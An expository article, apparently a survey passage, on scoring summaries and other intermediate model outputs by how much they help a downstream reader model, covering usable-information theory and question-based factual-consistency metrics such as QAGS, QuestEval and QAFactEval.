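# Judging intermediate AI outputs by how useful they are to a downstream model

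## How a text is scored by what another model can do with it

Language models often write intermediate text for a later step to use, such as a summary of a long document, an explanation of a decision, or reasoning that leads to a result. One way to judge this text is to give a second model a task and measure how much better it performs with the text than without it. The model that produces the text is the writer, the model that receives it is the reader, and the difference in the reader's performance is the gain.

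Chains of models like this now do a lot of ordinary work. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern behind research assistants such as Deep Research and coding tools such as Claude Code, in which a smaller model condenses a large amount of material and a larger one works from the condensed version. When the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which model caused the error. The smaller one may have dropped the key fact, or the larger one may have misread a good summary. Of the failures that came from the condensing step, He and colleagues found that 36% had a wrong answer in the condensed text, 33% had no answer, and 30% lacked details that the answer needed.

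### The parts of the test

A test of this kind has seven parts. A writer turns a source, such as a document, a question, or even the internal state of a model, into an intermediate text. A reader receives that text and attempts a task, such as answering a set of questions. The baseline is the comparison condition, most simply the same reader attempting the task without the text. The score is the rule that turns performance in the two conditions into a number.

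Suppose the source is a long report, the text is a one-page summary of it, and the task is to answer ten questions about the report. The reader answers 3 correctly with neither document, 7 with the summary, and 9 with the full report. The summary adds 7 − 3 = 4 correct answers and the full report adds 9 − 3 = 6, so the summary provides about two thirds of the report's benefit to this reader. The same summary could score quite differently with ten other questions or a different reader.

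### From human readers to model readers

Extrinsic evaluation means judging a text by how a task goes when someone uses it. Intrinsic evaluation means judging the text itself, on whether it is fluent, whether it covers the points an assessor thinks essential, and how closely it resembles an expert's own summary. Mani, House and colleagues (1999) drew this distinction in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*, their report on a US government trial of summarization systems. They also explained that comparing a summary to an ideal one is flawed because nobody can say what the ideal is. Many different summaries of a document would serve, and people who pick out its key sentences often disagree.

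The early tests used human readers. Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, gave some people original documents and others machine-condensed versions, and found no difference in comprehension. The government trial, which finished in May 1998, was much larger, with 51 professional analysts. In one task, they judged whether a news document was relevant to a topic, without knowing whether they had the full text or a summary. They took an average of 59 seconds per decision with the full text and 33 seconds with summaries of unrestricted length. They were nearly as accurate with the summaries. The F-score, which penalises both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.67 for the full text and 0.64 for the summaries.

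The trial also used the opening tenth of each document as a baseline. Analysts who saw only that were quick, at 23 seconds, but their F-score was 0.42. With system summaries of the same length, the F-score was 0.53, so the systems' choice of sentences helped beyond making the text shorter. In another task, where analysts sorted documents into categories, a bug gave every analyst the same 20 weak baseline texts. The baseline's F-score was 0.03, and the comparison with it was useless.

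The same questions can be used for intrinsic or extrinsic evaluation. The trial also included a question-answering task, which NIST's overview, *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000), classes as intrinsic. The task measured how many of the source's answers the summary contained, and nobody had to use the summary. The test would be extrinsic if a reader had to find the answers in the summary.

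*Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) scores a summary by how well a model can answer questions using it. The measure, called APES (Answering Performance for Evaluation of Summaries), takes its questions from the short human-written highlights that come with CNN and Daily Mail stories. Each question is a highlight with a name blanked out. For example, a highlight about Arsenal beating Burnley 1-0 gives one question that hides Arsenal and another that hides Burnley. A question-answering model trained on CNN stories then uses the summary to fill in the blanks, and the APES score is the percentage it gets right.

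The reader scored 85.5 when given the original highlights and 30.9 when Eyal and colleagues shuffled the words into random order. ROUGE-1, a common intrinsic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, gives the shuffled version a perfect 100 because every word is still there. The reader therefore relied on sentence structure as well as names.

Oddly, the reader scored 61.1 with the full articles, well below its score with the highlights. An article contains more than its highlights, but the reader has to pick the right name from among many wrong ones. Part of the gap is probably an artefact, since the questions came from the highlights and share their wording. The score with the full source is therefore a convenient upper limit but not a strict one, and the "possible 6" in the worked example means six for that reader on those questions.

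The reader's limits also affect the score. The APES reader had learned to answer only with names. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) reports that APES scores agreed with human judgments much better on a set of summaries with many names than on two broader collections.

### What the reader already knows

APES is a raw percentage, with no correction for blanks the reader could have filled without the summary. This probably mattered little in 2019, because the reader was a model built only to find the missing name in a news story. A current language model has broad knowledge and may fill many blanks without the summary, so the raw percentage can be badly misleading.

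A different reader model might answer 6 of the same ten questions correctly without the summary and 8 with it. The summary's raw score would then rise from 7 to 8, but its gain would halve from 4 to 2, even though the summary itself had not changed.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that look up passages and give them to a model before it answers. They define a passage's usefulness, for one model and one question, as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. The figures below show the percentage of questions answered correctly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, first with no passage and then with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The last column shows the difference.

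| Reader | No passage | With human-marked passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.52 | 90.67 | 15.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.19 | 88.04 | 28.85 |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.18 | 91.25 | 23.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.26 | 91.42 | 20.16 |

With passages, the two 8-billion-parameter models score less than three points apart. But the passages raised the Qwen model's score almost twice as much as Llama's, because its score without them was lower. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible from that model's baseline narrows the difference, to 62% for Llama and 71% for Qwen3 8B.

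A gain of zero is therefore ambiguous. The text may be worthless, the reader may already have known the answer, or the reader may have failed to use a good passage. Zhang and colleagues partly separate these cases by splitting the questions into those a model answers correctly unaided and those it does not. On the questions a model already knew, even the human-marked passages sometimes lowered its accuracy slightly, which can be detected only by comparison with a no-text baseline.

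*Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020) scores a summary by how much it helps a model restore missing words in the document it summarises. The model is BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words. The method hides about one word in six in a sentence, skipping words of fewer than four letters, and repeats with different words until it has hidden every eligible word. BERT attempts each set of hidden words twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops exactly as long as the summary. The full stops keep the two inputs the same length, because some of the apparent gain over an empty baseline might come from length alone. In practice, changing the filler made almost no difference to the scores.

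Their formula also brings out something that a subtraction of totals hides:

BLANC = (words restored only with the summary − words restored only with the filler) ÷ all hidden words

In the worked example, the reader went from 3 right answers to 7. It may have kept its 3 and added 4, or added 5 and lost one, perhaps because the summary contained a mistake. The gain is 4 in both cases, and only the paired counts show whether an answer was lost. BLANC scores can range from −1 to 1 but typically lie between 0 and 0.3. The measure has an obvious weakness with summaries that copy sentences word for word, since they give the reader the hidden words. This is a simple case of leakage, and Vasilyev and colleagues suggest skipping such pairs.

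Sometimes a sensible baseline already includes a good deal of text. For *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) collected survey answers from 858 US residents, along with their written reasons for some of those answers, and asked a model to predict each person's other opinions. The baseline gives the model the person's demographic details and one opinion without its explanation, so any gain comes from adding the explanation. Most explanations changed the predictions very little. The scores averaged 0.024 and ranged from −0.503 to 0.317, with negative scores for explanations that led the model away from what the person actually thought. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful, which may only mean that a longer answer touches on more of the test questions.

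### Usable information

The PRIMEX scores record how much probability the model put on the true answer, which is a finer measure than counting right answers. After reading a text, the model might raise the probability of the right option from 0.25 to 0.4 while a wrong one falls from 0.7 to 0.55. It still gives the wrong answer, so its accuracy has not changed, but the higher probability on the right option shows that the text was informative.

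Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general theory. They start from a fixed class of readers, which they write as V: all the predictors that some limit on computing power or design allows. The measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The usable information in a text X about an answer Y is then

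I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the class can reach without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any reader in the class can reach with it. The original name is predictive V-information. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose a question has four options. Without the text, the best reader in the class can only guess, so it gives the right option a probability of 0.25 and has a log loss of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. With the text, the best reader gives the right option a probability of 0.5, and its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The text has therefore supplied one bit. A text that made the answer certain would supply two bits, the maximum for this question. If the average gain across many texts and questions is one bit, the usable information is one bit.

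The score for a single question can be negative. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) score each question separately in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. Under this method, a text that lowers the probability of the right option from 0.25 to 0.125 scores −1 bit. The average for the whole class cannot be negative because of a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance: for every prediction a reader in the class can make, the class must also contain a reader that makes that prediction whatever it sees. If the texts are unhelpful on the whole, the best reader is one that ignores them.

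A single off-the-shelf model cannot be relied on to ignore a bad passage, so its average gain can be negative, which the theory rules out. Everyday tests also depart from the theory in another way, because it calls for the best reader in the class, both with and without the text. Frey and Ethayarajh approximate this by training two copies of a model, one given the texts and one given nothing, and testing both on fresh examples, but training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best version of it. The choice of class also affects how well usefulness can be estimated. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from a limited sample, and the bound loosens as the class grows richer. A very simple class makes estimation easier but may miss the connection between text and answer altogether.

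Shannon information, the standard measure in information theory, is the special case in which the class contains every possible reader, including those with unlimited computing power. Suppose the text for the four-option question is encrypted, and no reader in the class has the key or can break the cipher. The best reader still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25, so the usable information is zero. The Shannon information is the same as for the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. Decrypting the text adds no facts, but it raises the best reader's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, and the usable information from zero to one bit.

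The data processing inequality states that no computation on a piece of data can increase the Shannon information it holds about anything else. This limits what a channel can transmit, but it leaves out most of what makes processing useful to a reader with limited abilities. For example, a question that asks for 17 × 24 already fixes the answer, 408, so a page of working adds no Shannon information about it. A reader that cannot do the multiplication in one step may still need the working to get the answer. Summaries are useful for the same reason, because the writer has done some of the searching and sorting that the reader would otherwise have to do, and may do badly.

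On LongHealth, a set of synthetic patient records, He and colleagues found that working from summaries written by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave accuracy 4 points higher than the much larger GPT-4o achieved with the full records. On financial filings, the summaries recovered 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy with the full documents. So condensing a text can increase or slightly reduce the information a downstream model can use, depending on how much trouble that model has with the original.

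Most tests need one more adjustment because the reader already has some information, usually the question. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define the usable information that a text adds to what the reader already has. They also let the tester replace log loss with any other measure of success. If that measure is accuracy, the summary in the worked example carries 40 percentage points of usable information, provided its reader is the best in its class. In the paper's own example, a message in French carries no usable information for readers that know only English. To look for hidden content, they use the difference in usable information between two classes of reader, which they call the steganographic gap.

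### A score for a pair

The central difficulty with this approach is that a score, whether a gain of four questions or of one bit, depends on the class of readers in the formula as well as on the text. An encrypted page, for example, can be very useful, but only to a reader who can decrypt it. The differences between readers are smaller for ordinary prose, but they still exist. People who rely on these scores usually want to know something else, such as whether a summary is accurate or whether a person would understand it.

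For each of four models, Zhang and colleagues tried passages one at a time and listed those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. On two of their datasets, a given model's list included only about half of the passages that human annotators had chosen. Each model answered best from its own list, next best from the human-chosen passages, and worst from the lists made for other models.

That ordering needs to be interpreted with care because each model's list consists of passages that had already helped that model, so its lead is close to guaranteed. A list also has no passages for questions its model could answer unaided, so it doesn't help a second model that could not answer them. Some of the mismatch must therefore come from differences in the models' knowledge rather than in how they process text. Differences in processing may also matter, since the human-chosen passages that helped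 a model tended to be the ones whose wording was more predictable to that model.

He and colleagues, however, found that readers did no better with summaries from their own model family than with summaries from another. The writer's size mattered far more than the reader's. On LongHealth, moving from a writer of about 1 billion parameters to one of 7 billion in the same family raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. These results suggest that a poor summary is poor for most readers. They also tried a measure that involves no task, which estimates how much more likely a writer was to produce a given summary from its own source than from the other sources. On web text, higher scores went with lower error when a model then predicted the material (a correlation of −0.84). These findings are probably compatible with those of Zhang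 and colleagues. He and colleagues averaged over many questions and compared writers of very unequal ability, while Zhang and colleagues worked passage by passage, where one model's particular gaps matter more.

Agreement among models would not show whether people benefit. Frey and Ethayarajh measured usefulness to both models and people with product listings from Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Models had to predict from a listing whether an AI shopping assistant would select the product. Listings from before ChatGPT's release carried 0.645 bits of information about that choice, out of a maximum of 1. Later listings carried 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the remaining 0.355 bits. For people, the estimated change was a decrease of 0.015 bits, with a margin of error that includes zero.

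The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the human one rests on people's guesses about how well someone else with the listing could predict their choices. This kind of data also cannot show that sellers were writing for machines. But a test with only a model as reader would have shown a clear rise in what the listings conveyed, even though human readers apparently got no more from them.

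## Scoring summaries by asking questions

A summary's score depends on the questions as well as on the reader. APES took its questions from human-written highlights. Most later methods have a model write the questions from either the source document or the summary, and that choice determines which quality the score measures.

Coverage is how much of the important content a summary keeps. To test it, a model writes questions about the source, or about a reference summary written by a person, and the reader tries to answer them from the summary being tested. If the reader cannot answer a question, the summary has probably left something out.

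A summary is factually consistent if the source supports everything in it. To test this, a model writes questions about the summary, and the reader looks for the answers in the source. If the reader finds no answer, or one that differs from the summary's, the summary probably contains an error. The summary supplies only the questions and the expected answers. The reader never uses it to perform a task, so the test does not measure a gain.

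A summary can be consistent with its source but cover very little of it, like a single accurate sentence about a long report, or it can cover everything important but be unsafe to use because it includes several invented figures. Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth, since a summary that repeats the source's mistake is consistent with it. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) separates errors that contradict the source from errors that add to it. In the paper's example, the source reports an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary that places the earthquake in central Italy contradicts the source, and one that reports seven deaths adds information that isn't in the source.

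### How QAGS checks a summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a consistency metric called QAGS (Question Answering and Generation for Summarization). It works in six steps:

1. A program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
2. A question-writing model takes each answer, together with the summary, and writes ten questions that the answer should fit.
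3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and any question that the reader cannot answer from the summary. The 20 most probable questions remain.
4. The reader answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
5. A word-overlap measure, F1, compares the two answers. It gives 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they have no words in common, and something in between for a partial match.
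6. The average over all the questions is the QAGS score.

The paper's example is a report of a rugby match. The summary says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but in the report it was Joel Moon. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore gets a different name from each text and scores 0. A question about the length of the winning run gets "six matches" from both texts and scores 1. The summary also garbles the report's account of Ryan Hall being sent to the sin-bin, saying that he was sent to Leeds Rhino. When asked who was sent to Leeds Rhino, the reader finds no answer in the report, so this question scores 0. With just these three questions, the summary would score one third.

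To check the scores against human judgment, Wang and colleagues paid three people per summary to judge whether each sentence was consistent with the article. The summaries came from two news collections: CNN/DailyMail, where they stay close to the wording of the articles, and XSum, where they compress a BBC article into one heavily reworded sentence. The correlation between QAGS scores and the human judgments was 0.545 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.175 on XSum, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The highest correlations among the older metrics, which all compare a summary with a reference summary, were 0.297 and 0.132.

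QAGS was a large improvement for CNN/DailyMail but a small one for XSum. Part of the difference may come from the human judges, who agreed with each other less about XSum. The correlation also rose with the number of questions. On CNN/DailyMail it was 0.412 with ten questions, 0.545 with twenty and 0.579 with fifty.

Durmus, He and Diab published a very similar method, *FEQA*, also in 2020. It treats the phrase from the summary as the correct answer, so the reader needs to answer only from the source. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.320 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.263 on XSum. These figures are not directly comparable with those for QAGS, because Durmus and colleagues collected their own judgments and left out sentences copied straight from the article, which are the easy cases.

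### A false summary that passes

Suppose the source says "The firm dismissed 300 people in March" and the summary says "The firm hired 300 people in March". Here are three short questions that someone might ask:

| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| When? | March | March | 1 |
| What did the firm do to them? | hired | dismissed | 0 |

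The average of 0.67 makes the summary look mostly accurate, even though the summary reverses the source's main point. This happens because a wrong verb lowers the average no more than a wrong month does.

QAGS and FEQA could do even worse. Both build their questions around names and noun phrases, so the answers would be "the firm", "300 people" and "March", but not "hired". If the reader matches each phrase to the source without noticing that the verb has changed, the summary gets a perfect score.

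### Improving the parts

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried several options for each component of this kind of metric while holding the others fixed. They tested the results on SummaC, a benchmark that combines six collections of summaries that people have labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, so guessing gets about 50%.

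QAFactEval's best combination reached 77.5% accuracy on the benchmark's validation data. Asking only about names, instead of all noun phrases, cut this to 66.4%, because a typical summary had only three names to ask about. Replacing a trained answer-matching model with word-overlap F1 cut it to 71.7%. QAFactEval also drops any question that the reader cannot answer from the summary, because it is probably a bad question, and gives a score of 0 to any that the reader cannot answer from the source. Without either rule, accuracy fell to 67.4%.

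A better reader, however, hardly helped. Most of the readers tested came within two points of each other. The choice of question writer mattered more. The best one produced clumsy questions of about 17 words that copied most of the summary sentence. More fluent writers produced questions of about 10 words and did worse.

On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, against 68.2% for QuestEval, the best earlier question-based metric. Fabbri and colleagues report this 9.6-point gain as a 14% average improvement, in relative terms. QAFactEval's lead over entailment models, which judge directly whether one text supports another, was much smaller, since they scored 75.7%. A combination of QAFactEval and an entailment model, tuned on labelled examples, scored 79.5%, so each caught some errors that the other missed.

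### Coverage, and scores that mix the two

In *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth introduced QAEval. A model writes questions about a reference summary, and the score is the share that the reader model answers correctly from the summary being scored. To cover more of the reference's content, QAEval asks about all noun phrases as well as names, unlike APES. One of the three researchers wrote 801 questions by hand and compared them with the facts that experts mark in the Pyramid Method, the standard manual way of scoring a summary's content. Questions about noun phrases covered 91% of those facts, compared with 57% for questions about names.

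QAEval ranked summarization systems well but was much weaker at ranking individual summaries. On a 2008 benchmark, its ranking of 58 systems correlated at 0.88 with expert ratings, the same as the Pyramid Method. When it ranked different summaries of the same material, the correlation was 0.45, against 0.59 for the Pyramid Method and 0.48 for ROUGE-1, a simple word-counting measure. Deutsch and colleagues think noise explains the weaker result. A single summary gets about 110 questions, while a system's average uses more than 5,000, so many of the reader's mistakes cancel out.

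They checked this by answering the questions and judging the answers themselves on a small sample, which raised the correlation for individual summaries from 0.28 to 0.62. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but the result suggests that the idea was sound and the models of the time were the weak point.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, ran both tests and merged the results. If C is the consistency score and R is the coverage score, the QuestEval score is

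QuestEval = 2CR ÷ (C + R)

They compared the merged score and its two halves with expert ratings of consistency and of relevance, which is similar to coverage. The table gives the correlations.

| Source of the questions | With consistency ratings | With relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Source only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Each half of the score agrees best with the rating it was meant to track. Merging them gives the best average agreement, but it lowers the agreement on consistency and discards information that a user may need. An accurate summary that leaves out a lot (consistency 1, coverage 0.4) and a thorough summary full of errors (consistency 0.4, coverage 1) both get 0.57.

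Another weakness of QuestEval's coverage half is that it counts a question as covered if the reader predicts that the summary contains an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a summary would not lose marks for different wording, and they acknowledge this drawback. In the example of the firm, the source yields the question "What did the firm do to 300 people?" The false summary answers "hired", so it gets full credit for coverage, and only the consistency half can catch the error.

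Measuring coverage also requires deciding what is important. QuestEval trains a model to predict which questions a human editor's summary would answer and gives those questions more weight, so its scores reflect what one group of editors cared about. As Scialom and colleagues point out, the buyer and the seller named in a contract might want different summaries of it. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tailors the test to a particular reader. A model receives a description of the reader's role, field and information needs, and lists what a good summary for that person should contain. A model then marks each item as covered or not covered. This method needs no questions or answers, but its results depend on how well a model can predict what someone needs to know.

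### How single questions go wrong

Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions by hand. About 94% were mostly grammatical and fitted their answers, so badly formed questions were a minor problem. The question-answering model behaved correctly on 78%. In 14% of cases it misjudged whether the source contained an answer, and in 16% the word-overlap measure penalised a correct answer for its phrasing.

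Unanswerable questions are hard because the reader has to recognise that the answer is missing. Deutsch and colleagues scored their reader on this skill out of 100. It got 92.0 on the kind of data it was trained on, 75.3 on CNN/DailyMail summaries and 52.4 on the 2008 benchmark, where only 14% of the questions had an answer in the summary. A reader can also wrongly judge a question to be unanswerable. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, an article says that the band Twisted Sister will play two shows in honour of its late drummer, and the summary reports the two shows correctly. The reader was asked who would perform them and judged the question unanswerable from the article, so the summary scored 0 on that question. When forced to give an answer, the same reader named the right band.

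The two answers come from different texts, so they can mean the same thing but be worded differently. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have no words in common, so F1 gives them 0. On the 2008 benchmark, Deutsch and colleagues judged 84.3% of the reader's answers to be correct where a question had an answer and the reader attempted one. Exact matching accepted only 56.5% of them. A language model can now compare the answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested several ways of marking answers against human marking. Even the weakest model judge had a correlation of 0.653 with human marking, while F1 reached 0.451 at its most lenient setting.

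A newer problem is that the reader model can answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text it is given. This was difficult for the readers in QAGS and FEQA, which could only copy a phrase from that text. In a coverage test, a current language model can supply a fact that the summary omits, so the test misses the omission. In a consistency test, a summary might add the year a famous company was founded, which is not in the source. If the reader learned the year in training, its answer will match the summary and the unsupported addition will pass.

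Researchers usually try to stop the model from answering from prior knowledge by instructing it not to. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to use only what the text explicitly states and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" otherwise. A model may not always comply, so a more direct check would be a no-text baseline, in which the model answers the same questions without seeing the text.

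### Finding the error

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* that these metrics mostly fail to show where a summary is wrong. The metrics were thought to do this because if a question about the date fails, the date should be the error. Wang and colleagues presented this as an advantage of QAGS, and others built tools on it that correct summaries automatically.

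QuestEval and QAFactEval were tested on summaries in which people had marked the wrong words. Both were reasonably good at deciding whether a whole summary contained an error, and on one dataset they were the best methods tested. But they were very poor at identifying which phrase was wrong. On every dataset, a crude rule that marks a word as wrong if it does not appear in the source did better.

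The main cause is that questions copy errors from the summary. In one example, a summary says that someone has been collecting matchbox labels for 15 years. The source mentions the labels but not the 15 years. To check the labels, the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A careful reader finds no answer in the source, so the metric wrongly marks the labels as an error. In one dataset, 93% of the questions QAFactEval generated from XSum summaries with errors contained an unsupported detail copied from the summary. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval correctly marked 92.8% of accurate phrases as supported when the question contained no copied errors, but only 65.4% when it contained an unsupported detail.

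The same thing happens with the firm that dismissed 300 people. A question-writing model would probably ask something like "How many people did the firm hire in March?" rather than just "How many people?" A strict reader finds no hiring in the source, so "300" scores 0. The questions about the firm and the month also contain the word "hire", so they fail too. The summary's overall score of 0 is fair, but the metric has marked three correct phrases as errors and has not tested the one wrong word, "hired". Kamoi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the wrong words in their data were outside names and noun phrases, the only parts these metrics test. They left those words out of the comparison, so their results, if anything, overstate how well the metrics perform.

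Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be too vague. For example, if a summary mentions only Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one possible answer. But the source also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so someone answering from the source may name those counties instead, which makes Cambridgeshire look like a mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether the question-writing model was at fault by having people write the questions instead. Annotators wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that still made sense, the longest reasonable one, and others in between. None of these lengths located errors better than the automatic questions did. Results improved only when the researchers used the marked errors to pick the most successful question for each phrase. This can't be done in practice, because the right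 length depends on where the errors are, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

This is strong evidence against using failed questions to locate a summary's errors. It is weaker evidence against the overall score, because a question that fails for the wrong reason still lowers the score of a summary that contains errors. This also helps explain why QAFactEval's long questions worked so well. A question that repeats nearly the whole sentence tests whether the source supports that sentence, which an entailment model tests directly. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment.

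A more capable reader would probably not remove the difficulty, because a reader that is better at spotting false premises will more often reject a question about a correct phrase when another part of the question is false. The reader could be told to identify the false part, but it would then be checking a statement, which doesn't require a question.

### Questions or a direct judgment

QAGS, FEQA, QAEval, QuestEval and QAFactEval date from when each step needed its own specially trained model. A single language model can now write the questions, answer them and compare the answers. It can also judge the summary without questions, either by reading both texts and giving a rating or by checking the summary's statements one by one.

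LongSumEval is a recent question-based metric of the first kind. The model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source to test coverage and 4 to 10 about the summary to test consistency, including "how" and "why" questions, which the older metrics rarely included. Nguyen and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on seven datasets using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. With a 32-billion-parameter model and its best matching method, its correlation for consistency was 0.683 on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, compared with 0.567 for QuestEval. On XSum it was only 0.203. On long government reports, no version had a statistically significant correlation for consistency, though coverage reached 0.515. LongSumEval's coverage score, like QuestEval's, counts a question as covered if it gets any answer, even a wrong one.

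These comparisons were with older question-based metrics, so they do not show whether the questions are useful. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the failed questions back to a model as instructions for revising the summary. For patent summaries that started with low coverage, the average coverage score rose from 0.430 to 0.790. However, the same kind of question-based score guided the revision and measured the result, and summaries chosen for their low scores would tend to score somewhat higher on a second measurement anyway. On scientific papers, revising all the summaries raised coverage by 10% and lowered consistency by 6%.

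Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, come closest to a direct comparison. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to score summaries of 6,370 BBC articles in two ways. In the first, the model wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them from both the summary and the article. In the second, it listed the facts in the summary and judged whether the article supported each one. To test each method's reliability, they also checked every summary against itself, which should give a score of 1. The question method gave scores between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the summarizer, and fact-checking gave scores between 0.87 and 0.93. For both methods, the shortfall from 1 was larger than most of the differences between the summarizers.

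Gilhuly and Shahzad's self-check reveals false alarms but not missed errors, so a fact-checker that approved everything would score a perfect 1. But they also cite earlier results on SummEval, where a fact-checking metric matched human judgments of consistency better than a question-based one did, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo in both. They suggest that a model can list everything a summary says more easily than it can write questions that cover everything. Yes-or-no questions can at least catch a wrong verb. The answer to "Did the firm hire 300 people?" is "yes" according to the summary and "no" according to the source, though the question is just the summary's statement rephrased.

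Both methods gave their lowest scores to the BBC's own summaries, which journalists had written. An earlier manual check found that 37% of the collection's English summaries contained information that readers could not infer from the article. Journalists add background they know to be true, and a consistency test counts this as an error.

Models that judge summaries directly also have faults, and the evidence about them is mixed. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five model judges broadly agreed with human raters that human-written summaries were more informative and more faithful than model-written ones. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which tested nine smaller models and collected more than 94,000 judgments, the judges tended to prefer model-written summaries, especially those that shared few words with the human-written one. The first study took steps to reduce bias in its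 judges, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Ratings can also depend on details that should not matter. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines how a judge's agreement with people changes when a five-point scale has a different range, for example 0 to 4 or 3 to 7. According to *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), no single model was the best judge of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together, and accuracy varied between subjects and languages.

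Question-based metrics still appear in recent work such as *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, which describes both QAGS and QuestEval. But they cost more to run, and, as *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they can fail at either the question-writing or the answering step. For judging consistency, the available evidence favours checking statements directly. That evidence comes largely from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, so the size of the advantage with current models is uncertain. The case for questions is stronger for judging coverage, because a list of questions fixes in advance what the summary should contain, and people can inspect and correct the list.

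### Scores without questions

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon objected to questions for a different reason. Someone has to choose them from the vast number that a text could prompt, and a different choice might give a different score. Their measure, BLANC, scores a summary by how much it helps a model restore hidden words in the source. It avoids the problem of choosing questions by testing nearly every word of four letters or more. One version places the summary in front of each source sentence, while another briefly trains the model on the summary and then tests the model without it. The two versions gave similar values in early tests.

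In a test of whether BLANC rewards content, real summaries almost always scored higher than random sentences from the same article. Ten people also rated 555 summaries, and BLANC agreed with the average rating at least as well as about three of the ten raters did. The same was true of ROUGE, which, unlike BLANC, needs a reference summary.

BLANC is a poor detector of errors. On the SummaC benchmark, Fabbri and colleagues found that it had a balanced accuracy of 61.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The example of the firm shows why. In "The firm dismissed 300 people in March", the words long enough to hide are "firm", "dismissed", "people" and "March", and the false summary supplies three of them. It may lead the model to guess "hired" instead of "dismissed", but the model might well have missed that word without the summary. BLANC is closer to a test of coverage, because it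 mostly measures how much of the source's vocabulary and subject matter a summary conveys.

*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) compares the probability a model gives the source text with and without the summary, instead of counting restored words. This change parallels the move from measuring accuracy to measuring usable information. The model, usually GPT-2, predicts the document from beginning to end rather than filling gaps.

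*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary omits facts from its source. It keeps the summary fixed, changes one fact in the source, and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. If the edit changes the number of people a firm dismissed from 300 to 500, a summary that mentions 300 should become less likely, while one that gives no number should be almost unaffected. A small drop therefore suggests that the summary omitted the fact. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones with four open-weight models. The score depended on the particular fact, as intended, but also on the source's wording, so a paraphrase that preserves every fact can still change the score.

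## Scoring explanations by whether they help predict a model's answers

An explanation of a model's answer is a claim about the model as well as about the subject of the question. One way to test the explanation is to check whether it helps a reader predict the model's answer, right or wrong. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. In the simplest test, the reader makes one prediction from the input alone and another from the input and the explanation.

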